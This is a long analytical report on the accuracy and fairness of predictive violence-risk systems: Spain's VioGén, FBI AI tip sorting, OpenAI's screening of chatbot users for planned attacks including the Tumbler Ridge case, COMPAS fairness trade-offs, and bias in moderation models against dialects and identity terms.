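In a January 2026 white paper on police reform, the government promised about £115 million over three years for AI in policing and a national centre, Police.AI. The plans cover many uses besides scoring people. The centre could run silent trials of scoring systems before any force relies on them.

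### Spain's VioGén

Police who respond to domestic violence have good reason to predict further violence, because they already know of a possible victim and attacker and have to decide how much protection to provide. Spain's Interior Ministry has used a system called VioGén for this since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer answers about 35 questions about the attack, the man and her circumstances. A formula converts the answers into a risk level, which determines how often the police check on her. Officers can raise the level but not lower it.

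The ministry refused to give outside auditors access to the system's data, so the Eticas Foundation based its 2022 audit on public figures and interviews with 31 women. The foundation found that the system had put 45% of cases in 2021 in the lowest category, "unappreciated" risk, and that officers left the system's risk level unchanged about 95% of the time. Many of the women said that the questions were confusing or that they had answered them while still in shock.

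The New York Times investigated the killings in 2024. Government figures showed that since 2007, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whose risk VioGén had already assessed. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had been rated as negligible or low risk. One was Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her in 2022, seven weeks after the police classified her risk as low.

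These are terrible failures, but the formula could still be better than chance. If, for example, 80% of all women in the system were at the two lowest levels, the higher levels would have contained 20% of the women and 44% of those killed, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. The government says the women killed make up about 0.03% of cases, so at that ratio only about one in 1,500 of the women at the higher levels would be killed. The true ratio could be higher, because police protection may have saved some women at those levels.

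With such a low base rate, the police could not safely use any formula to decide whom to leave without protection. Spain partly accepted this in 2025, when a new version of VioGén removed the lowest category, so every woman in the system is now rated at low risk or above. But the system can't help a woman who never contacts the police, and about three-quarters of the women killed by partners in Spain had made no report.

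### Forecasting injuries in an American city

Berk and Sorenson's machine-learning forecast used richer police forms, but 92% of its alerts were still wrong. Officers recorded details such as whether the offender was polite, whether the victim was crying and whether furniture was out of place.

The most important predictor by far was whether the first incident happened in the first three months of 2013. The date mattered only because the data ended on 31 December, which gave a man reported in January almost a year to injure his partner again, compared with a few weeks for a man reported in December. Some of the 763 false alarms may therefore have been correct predictions of injuries in 2014. Earlier reports of domestic violence were the second most important predictor, but their link to further injury was weak.

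Berk and Sorenson then looked for what the most dangerous offenders have in common. They had too few real examples, so they used a program that repeatedly mixed and altered the characteristics of invented offenders and kept those with the highest predicted risk. It produced 500 invented men, almost all with a predicted risk of 70% or more. In every case, both partners were under 30, the police had made an arrest, there had been earlier reports, and a court had at some time issued a protection order.

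That profile might suggest questions for further research, but using it as a test would be a mistake. None of the 500 matched a real person in the data, so they can't be used to count false alarms. Some had impossible combinations of traits, such as being both Black and white. The researchers also warn that their data can't support conclusions about race, partly because some victims may be more willing than others to call the police.

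### The FBI and school-attack tips

In May 2026, FBI director Kash Patel said AI had helped the bureau prevent two school attacks. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks* quotes him as saying that agents stopped a "school massacre" in North Carolina after AI helped sort a tip. He said the bureau also stopped a shooting at a school in New York after a tip from private-sector partners who were building AI systems.

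The software doesn't seem to have discovered either plan by itself. In North Carolina, someone had already contacted the FBI, and the public account of the New York case doesn't make clear whether a person or a program first noticed the threat. According to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026), the software transcribes calls to the bureau's tip centre, summarises them and compares them with other complaints. It then gives each tip a "lead value" so that examiners see the most threatening ones first.

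Faster sorting of tips to the FBI could save lives. In January 2018, a caller warned the bureau that Nikolas Cruz might attack a school, but staff closed the tip without passing it to the local field office. The next month, he killed 17 people at his former school in Parkland, Florida. The bureau receives thousands of tips a week, and a tired examiner could miss a similar warning.

Tips are also a much better starting point than the whole population. The FBI hasn't published the real figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose it receives 260,000 tips a year and 50 of them describe a real plan to attack a school. The base rate is one in 5,200, almost 200 times the rate in the earlier example of 50 future attackers among 50 million students. If the software gave a high value to 40 of the 50 real plans and to 4% of the other tips, about one in 260 high-value tips would describe a real plan.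 Examiners would have about 200 high-value tips a week to read first, which seems manageable.

To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how many tips it has scored, how many scored high, and how many of those described a real plan. The number of real plans that scored low matters even more. In the example, ten real plans would sit near the bottom of the pile, and the software would do harm if examiners stopped reading before they reached them. The FBI would also have to show how much later an examiner would have reached the North Carolina tip without the software. The only accuracy figure in the Washington Examiner's account of Patel's claims is 80%, for translation.

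Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, complained that Patel had offered no evidence for his claims. Officials have continued to promote the technology. In September, the FBI's deputy director said it helps the bureau identify and act on threats more quickly (CBS News, *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*). In November, Patel (2026) described the bureau's technology upgrades again in *The new FBI*.

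Someone still has to make a difficult decision about a high-value tip. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Team Approach to Keeping Potential Attackers Off ‘Pathway to Violence’* describes tips about a 19-year-old in Texas who admired the Uvalde school shooter, posted photographs of himself with weapons and said he wanted to die in a shootout with police. Investigators searched his home and found no weapons, and he denied planning an attack. A team of threat specialists took up the case. Software could have moved those tips to the front of the queue, but it couldn't have determined what he intended to do.

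### The European ban on predicting crime

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as behaviour, finances or movements. The Act's examples of characteristics that can't justify such a prediction by themselves include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

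The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The ban doesn't cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. For example, a detective could use software to analyse evidence about a suspect in a shooting. But the European Commission's guidelines require the human assessment to be meaningful, so a department that lets software make the prediction can't escape the ban by having an officer approve every score without thinking about it.

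VioGén probably falls outside the ban because it assesses a man after a woman has reported specific violence. Chicago's list would be harder to classify because, although arrests are verifiable events, its first version scored people only by what had happened to others arrested with them or with their associates.

The ban also applies only to predictions that a person will commit a crime. It doesn't cover software that predicts who will become a victim, or most systems that predict where crime will happen. The Act classes police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim as "high-risk", so they will have to meet stricter requirements from December 2027. A European police force could therefore lawfully use a model like Heller and colleagues', but the law wouldn't by itself ensure that the people at highest risk were offered help instead of a police visit.

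## What happens when chatbot companies look for planned attacks?

Police forces score people who already appear in their records, whereas a chatbot company has to search all its users, almost none of whom are planning violence. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. But a chatbot company can read long private conversations, in which some people write things they have told nobody else.

### From a flag to the police

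In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post from 28 April, the company describes how it looks for users who may be planning violence:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "threat" or "harmless", and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering.
2. Trained staff read what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
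3. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk using structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations suggest an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

A user doesn't have to mention a target, a weapon and a date for a case to reach the last step. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Users can appeal against a ban, but the post mentions no way to appeal against a referral to the police.

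OpenAI's reviewers have more context than Gaggle's, but the post doesn't describe them asking the user questions, as tip-line counsellors do. The post also gives no figures for any of the four steps, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how often the company's flags or referrals are right.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

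Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home on 10 February 2026. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police said she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

Accounts differ on what happened inside OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page from Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the people suing OpenAI claim two reviewers believed the user posed a credible threat and recommended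 contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI maintains that the case did not meet its threshold.

OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public, so the ban had not kept her off ChatGPT or helped the company keep track of her. In spring 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to DW.

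O'Leary wrote in a letter of 26 February that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago", and that it would refer the same account under the new criteria. Global News asked when the change took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI changed the criteria before the shooting, it could have gone back to the accounts it had banned under the old ones, including this one. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. That review would show how many other cases met the new criteria but not the old ones. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a result.

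By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in California over the shooting. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for 30 of them, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province also sued, seeking money for its recovery costs and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all the cases.

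*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that on 3 December the judge ordered Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT to be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. The judge was deciding whether the conversations should stay secret, not whether OpenAI should have warned anyone. The conversations may help outsiders judge how alarming the account looked in June 2025, but only if they ignore everything Van Rootselaar wrote after the ban.

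### The hindsight problem

OpenAI's software flagged a user who later killed eight people. This shows that detection worked in this case, but not that the company could have predicted the attack. Someone looking back from the shooting sees a single alarming account, whereas the reviewers in June 2025 had many flagged accounts and didn't know which, if any, belonged to a future killer.

Whether the decision was reasonable depends on how many other accounts looked just as dangerous that quarter but belonged to people who hurt nobody, and OpenAI hasn't published that number. The police could have looked into 50 such accounts but not 50,000. If the number was that large, a decision that looks indefensible now might have been reasonable at the time.

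This one case is also weak evidence of how many attackers the software would catch. Flagging one attacker out of one shows only that the sensitivity is at least 5%, by the rule used earlier.

The hindsight argument is weaker if the plaintiffs are right that two reviewers thought the police should know about the account, because the reviewers reached that view before the shooting. Their advice deserved much more weight if reviewers recommended calling the police twice a year than if they did so twenty times a day. If the Wall Street Journal's report is correct, a dozen employees were involved, which suggests that the account stood out, since no company could give every flag that much attention.

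### What a lower threshold would do

All the numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose that in one quarter a chatbot company flags 100,000 accounts for violence, and that 20 of those users will seriously attack someone unless someone intervenes. The table shows how many people the company would refer to the police at four thresholds. The last column shows how many extra harmless users it would refer for each extra attacker, compared with the row above.

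| What it takes to refer a user | Attackers referred (of 20) | Harmless users referred (of 99,980) | PPV | Extra harmless users per extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated target, weapon and date | 4 | 46 | 8% | 12 |
| A credible plan with details missing | 10 | 490 | 2% | 74 |
| An apparent wish to hurt someone | 16 | 9,984 | 0.16% | 1,582 |
| Any flag | 20 | 99,980 | 0.02% | 22,499 |

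The strictest rule misses 16 of the 20 attackers. The rule in the second row catches six more, and many people would accept the false alarms it adds. The rule in the third row catches another six, but police forces would then receive about 110 referrals a day, nearly all of them about harmless people. Each further step down the table adds more false alarms per extra attacker caught, because the stricter rules already catch the most obvious cases.

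After June 2025, OpenAI stopped expecting a user to spell out the target, means and timing, a change that resembles the move from the first row to the second. The real numbers could be much better or worse than these, depending on how well reviewers can tell planners from other angry people.

OpenAI can also respond to doubtful cases without involving the police. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may suspend an account after several such chats. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. A parent can ask the teenager what they meant, which OpenAI's reviewers apparently don't do, but an alert won't help if the parent is the cause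 of the problem.

### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the company left out. It didn't say:

- how many users or conversations the referrals came from
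- which countries or agencies received them
- how many concerned threats against particular people
- how many led to arrests or charges
- how the total compared with earlier quarters

It also didn't say how many accounts its systems had flagged or how many referrals turned out to be mistaken, so the figure can't be used to calculate a PPV.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI says that its current criteria would have covered Van Rootselaar's account. If that is true and the company applies the criteria consistently, accounts at least as alarming as hers can't greatly outnumber its referrals. There would then be a few hundred per quarter worldwide, or about 15 a week, whereas the FBI alone handles thousands of tips a week. So it probably would have been practical to report every account like hers. This estimate is rough, because the criteria and the number of users may have changed since 2025,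 and because a company can easily say after a massacre that it would now act differently.

OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim about disrupted plots. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

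The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty, and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed and not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked evidence that might show, for example, whether he was developing a story with ChatGPT or whether the chatbot had introduced the idea of violence.

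Neither the man's arrest nor his release shows whether he was planning to kill his son. If he was, the referral may have saved the boy's life. If he wasn't, he spent nearly eight weeks in custody because of a false alarm.

The man in the case OpenAI uses probably isn't among the 200 or more people it referred in the third quarter. If he spent 54 days in custody up to 13 August, his detention began around 20 June, and OpenAI must have referred him before that.

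OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months after that. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to reporting particular figures, such as the number of referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful report would give the number of accounts at each step, including the cases in which reviewers wanted to call the police and managers refused. OpenAI could also get a rough measure of sensitivity by checking whether each publicly named attacker had an account and whether its systems had flagged it. The company has already searched for one attacker's accounts, after Tumbler Ridge.

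OpenAI publishes exact figures for other kinds of contact with the authorities. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 government emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 child exploitation reports that the company sent to a US clearing house. A general policy against publishing such numbers therefore does not explain the lack of detail about violence.

It is harder to find out how other chatbot companies handle threats. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, February 2026) described decisions about when to tell the police as "entirely internal and opaque". Owen and Hayes wrote mainly about OpenAI, which has since published an outline of its process, but they wanted the law to make every large chatbot company disclose its thresholds.

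### Should the law require companies to report?

OpenAI already contacts the police voluntarily, but Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge attack, argues that the company had a legal responsibility to act on its reviewers' warnings. He points to a California case that gave psychotherapists a duty to protect people their patients threaten, and says ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that it had no duty to warn anyone. It also argues that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games.

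Stacey's comparison fits the reviewers best, because a reviewer who has concluded that a user is dangerous is in much the same position as a therapist who has concluded that about a patient. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions, whereas a chatbot company has to pick out a few strangers from hundreds of millions of users.

Canadian politicians have also pushed for outside control. BusinessWorld reports that after meeting OpenAI in February, Solomon said "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

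On the other side, OpenAI has warned of "over-enforcement", as MobileSyrup (2026) reports. It was concerned that young people could be harmed if, for instance, police turned up unannounced at their door. Owen and Hayes, who work on technology policy at McGill University, consider that worry fairly reasonable. They also object to making compulsory reporting the centre of the law, because companies would have to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They argue that reporting is also a last resort and doesn't make the chatbot itself safer. But they don't think OpenAI should make these trade-offs alone, and want a regulator to oversee the thresholds.

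Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, is closer to their approach than to a simple duty to report. According to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, chatbot operators would have to reduce the risk of harmful behaviour by their chatbots, publish safety plans and take "emergency measures in crisis situations". Fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. The Government of Canada (2026) mentions no duty to report users to the police in its outline of the bill. Later regulations would set much of the detail, so it isn't clear what the emergency measures would involve.

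The United States already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find. A similar duty to report planned violence would be harder to apply. A trained reviewer can usually recognise an illegal image by looking at it, but nobody can tell as reliably from a conversation whether a person will attack someone, so the duty would need a threshold for reporting.

The penalties would influence where companies set that threshold. If a company were penalised heavily for missing an attacker but not for reporting a harmless person, it would have an incentive to report more people. In the example, it could move from the second row of the table to the third, which would reduce its legal risk from six attackers but send the police another 9,494 harmless users. If the duty applied only once a reviewer had judged someone dangerous, a company could avoid it by reviewing fewer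 accounts. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by requiring a minimum level of review, protecting companies that follow an approved threshold in good faith, and making them publish how many referrals came to nothing.

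## Who is wrongly flagged more often, and why?

A false-positive rate can be low overall but high for a particular group. If software wrongly flags 2% of a school's harmless students, it could be flagging 1% of those in the majority and 6% of those in a minority that makes up a fifth of the school.

Gaps like this have at least four causes. Official records partly reflect how closely the police watched someone. Models misread some dialects and faces. Some software treats words such as "gay" as signs of abuse. And some schools use more monitoring software than others, so their students face more false alarms even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

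### Records and the surveillance ceiling

Most offences enter a person's record only if the police find out about them. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, 2020). A tool that counts earlier arrests can therefore give different scores to two people who behaved the same way. Chicago's list counted arrests even when they ended in acquittal.

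Pollanen shows how this can make alerts about violence less reliable for a heavily policed group, and calls the effect the "surveillance ceiling". Suppose a tool flags anyone whose record contains two risk markers, an earlier arrest and a pending charge. In each of two groups, 3% of people will be violent, and half of the violent people have each marker. Each marker also appears in the records of 10% of harmless people in the first group and 20% in the second, because police stop the second group more often.

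If the markers occur independently, the tool flags 25% of the violent people in both groups, but it flags 1% of the harmless people in the first group (10% of 10%) and 4% in the second (20% of 20%). Each marker is twice as common among harmless people in the second group, so the false-positive rate there is four times as high with two markers and would be eight times as high with three. The two-marker tool has a likelihood ratio of 25 in the first group and about 6 in the second, so its PPV is 44% in the first and 16% in the second.

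Pollanen gives a more realistic example with ten markers, which tend to occur together.

| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people with any given marker | 15% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| PPV at a base rate of 3% | 64% | 11% |

Pollanen proves that, under the model's assumptions, the best PPV (the share of flags that are correct) the tool can reach at any threshold is no higher for the more policed group than for the less policed one.

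The proof assumes that both groups are equally violent, that the markers are independent, and that the tool simply counts them. It also assumes that heavier policing adds markers only to the records of harmless people. This last assumption is the least realistic, because officers who stop more people will also learn more about those who later become violent. When Pollanen made each marker somewhat more common among violent people in the more heavily policed group (75% instead of 68%), the gap in PPV shrank from about sixfold to fivefold.

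In the two-marker example, if heavier policing also doubled the share of violent people with each marker, from 50% to 100%, both groups would have a likelihood ratio of 25 and the gap would disappear. The ceiling therefore depends on heavier policing adding proportionally more to harmless people's records than to violent people's. That is plausible if most violent people already have long records, but researchers would have to check it for each tool.

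The COMPAS data from Broward County fit the prediction. Black defendants had an average of 3.54 risk factors and white defendants had 1.96, a ratio of 1.8. Among defendants who were not re-arrested for violence, COMPAS had labelled 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white defendants high risk, a ratio of 2.9. But the same pattern could appear if the extra risk factors reflected real differences in behaviour, because a tool that flags only people with high counts magnifies any difference in the average count. Pollanen offers the figures as an illustration and doesn't claim they show that surveillance caused the gap.

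### Why PPV and error rates can't all be equal

The argument over COMPAS began in 2016, when ProPublica looked at reoffending of any kind. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Critics answered that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that both claims could be true.

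In the data she used, COMPAS had a false-positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. It missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. These figures imply nearly equal PPVs, about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

Chouldechova's formula is the odds rule rearranged. If p is the base rate and s is the sensitivity, then

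false-positive rate = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People later recorded as violent | 200 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 100 | 50 |
| False alarms | 100 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 50% |
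| PPV | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 12.5% (100 of 800) | 5.6% (50 of 900) |

Lowering group A's false-positive rate to 5.6% would limit the tool to 44 false alarms there. If it still caught 100 violent people, its PPV in group A would rise to 69%, so an alert there would be more likely to be correct than one in group B. The tool could keep the PPV at 50% by catching only 44 violent people in group A, but its sensitivity there would then be 22%, less than half of group B's.

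Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to be violent.
- Harmless people have the same average score in both groups.
- Violent people have the same average score in both groups.

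All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. If harmless people score x on average and violent people score y, the average score in a group with base rate p is x + p(y − x). Calibration requires this to equal p. If x and y are the same in two groups with different base rates, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the tool never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can't all hold even approximately unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The same limits apply to judges who estimate risk without software.

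Calibrated scores don't always produce alerts with equal PPV across groups, although Chouldechova treats them as if they did. Alerts cover everyone above the threshold, and one group may have more people far above it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) uses this to find conditions under which calibrated scores can also give equal error rates at a threshold, and achieves both with COMPAS. But if the base rates differ, alerts from such a tool will still be right more often in one group than in the other.

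### Is a calibrated score fair?

Defenders of calibrated scores argue that people who pose the same risk should get the same treatment, whatever their race. Even if a court does this, one group can have a higher false-positive rate than another. Suppose a judge detains everyone whose risk is above 50%. If one group has many people with a 60% risk, the judge detains all of them, and the 40% who would not have reoffended are false alarms. A group of people mostly at 10% risk would have hardly any false alarms.

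*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality, meaning that error rates depend on people far from the threshold as well as those near it. An unequal false-positive rate therefore can't prove discrimination by itself. To equalise the rates, the judge might have to release a person from one group and detain someone from the other who poses the same risk.

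This is a good defence of treating equal risks equally, but harmless people in the group with more false alarms still suffer more from them. Chouldechova argues that this may sometimes justify equalising error rates, especially if a high score leads to a harsher penalty. The racial gap in COMPAS's false-positive rates doesn't come only from defendants with long records or serious charges, since she found that it persisted among people charged with minor offences who had similar numbers of earlier offences.

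A more basic objection is that calibration to re-arrest differs from calibration to reoffending. Fogliato and colleagues asked how the COMPAS results would change if white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants, but the police had failed to catch the extra white reoffenders. To simplify the calculation, they assumed that the records were complete for Black defendants and that nobody was wrongly arrested.

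Each gap could be larger or smaller than it appeared, depending on the share of uncaught reoffenders COMPAS had rated high risk. The gap in false-positive rates would be smaller only if that share was below about 23%, and the gap in missed cases only if it was above about 52%. The two gaps therefore can't both be smaller, and if the share was between those figures, both would be larger. Equal base rates would not by themselves make COMPAS's errors equal.

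This objection is strongest for drug offences and weaker for violence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at a higher rate for assault and robbery. This was mainly because fewer incidents led to an arrest in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police there may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents may trust the police too little to cooperate.

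Some Black defendants counted as false alarms may therefore have committed an assault that never led to an arrest, in which case the 14.2% is too high. The study can't settle this because it covers only crimes known to the police. But the case that records are skewed seems stronger for a violence score's inputs, such as drug arrests, than for the violent arrests researchers use to test it.

### Speech and faces that models misread

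Software that reads messages usually learns from messages that people have labelled, so it can repeat the labellers' misunderstandings. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the early evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias that year in models trained on five collections. The labelling was part of the problem, since people were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect.

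Gaggle's models could have the same weakness, because they learned from millions of labels given by the company's own staff.

More recent models still score dialects differently. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a widely used toxicity model and found that its average score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English. These averages don't show how much false-positive rates differ, because that also depends on where the operator sets the threshold for an alert.

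*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) measured false-positive rates for anger on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American English. Only Black annotators who spoke the dialect judged which emotions the tweets expressed. SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the non-angry tweets with many of these features, compared with 25% of the other non-angry tweets. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had a lower false-positive rate overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high for tweets with many of these features as for the others.

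The models reacted more strongly than the Black annotators did to swearing and slurs that are common in the dialect. The gap probably isn't due to strict labelling by the Black annotators, because they generally saw more emotion in the tweets than the other annotators did. But there were only three Black annotators, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014. An angry message isn't necessarily a threat, so the gap might be smaller or larger for a threat detector.

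Slurs that a community has reclaimed are a harder test, since the same word can express affection or contempt. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared the judgements of eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts with those of people from the communities concerned. Every system had low agreement with those people, and for an anti-Black slur, agreement was no better than chance for nearly all of them. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though it was designed to check conversations with chatbots rather than social media posts.

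Adding definitions of reclaimed and hateful use to the prompt helped some systems and made others worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most, but only because it gave lower scores to all posts, including the hateful ones. The general models in the test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and current ones may do better.

Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, also tested how well five freely available systems could tell hateful posts from harmless ones with similar wording in 11 languages. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. A system that close to chance can't reduce false alarms in those languages without missing more real abuse.

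None of these tests used Gaggle, GoGuardian or Lightspeed, and none measured errors about violence. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, had no audit of Gaggle for bias. It is reasonable to suspect that such products wrongly flag Black students more often, but this evidence doesn't show whether they do, or by how much.

When software reads emotion from faces, its negative labels can also be wrong more often for some racial groups than for others. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) tested two research models on photographs of people from seven racial groups. Among the faces that the models labelled with a negative emotion such as anger or sadness, 33% of the Black people and 23.4% of the white people were smiling. The share was even higher for people labelled East Asian, Indian or Southeast Asian. These figures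 measure how often a negative label was obviously wrong, not the false-positive rate. They also don't directly measure errors by fight detectors, some of which use only the movements of a person's joints.

### Words about identity

A keyword list that includes "gay" because bullies use it as an insult will also flag a student who writes about being gay. Trained models can make the same mistake. If most of the training examples that contain a word are abusive, the model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse, as Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018. Sabadin and colleagues report that researchers found in 2021 that a popular toxicity service scored the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

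Commercial services had not solved the problem by 2025. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five that detect hate speech, including products from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. One experiment changed only the group mentioned in neutral sentences, to show whether the word itself raises the hate-speech score. Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised it the most overall, and raised it in every service. The effect was small for Black people and women, and terms for Latino people often lowered the score. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

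In one extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people in a collection. Only 200 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless posts. The services also missed a lot of hate speech that contained no slurs, so raising the threshold for flagging would leave more people exposed to abuse.

These disparities were measured in products on sale, whereas the dialect studies mostly tested research models. But Hartmann and colleagues measured errors in detecting hate speech, and they grouped posts by the people mentioned, not by who wrote them. A gay student probably writes about being gay more often than his classmates do, so he would probably get more false alarms from such a system, but the study doesn't show how many.

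*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) points out that a student whose message is flagged may be seen by a social worker or disciplinary officer and end up with a disciplinary record. An alert can also reveal a student's sexuality to staff or parents, even if everyone who reads it sees at once that there is no threat. Durham's school board dropped Gaggle over a similar risk. To measure the risk of outing, a district would have to count every alert that revealed a student's sexuality or gender identity, including those that staff closed as non-issues.

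### Disability and hospital records

Hurkadli and Stewart (2026) argue in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* that expanded school surveillance disproportionately harms several groups, including students with disabilities, by bringing them into more contact with the police and school discipline. Threat assessments could contribute to this, because classmates and teachers could easily report a student more often if his disability makes him shout or repeat violent phrases.

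Staff might assess disabled students more often because these students make more threats, or because teachers report their harmless outbursts more readily. A high number of assessments alone would therefore not show that staff wrongly suspect them. Comparing the results of the assessments would help. If staff judged 15% of the threats by other students serious but only 5% of those by disabled students, teachers would probably be reporting disabled students on weaker evidence, provided staff judged both groups by the same standard.

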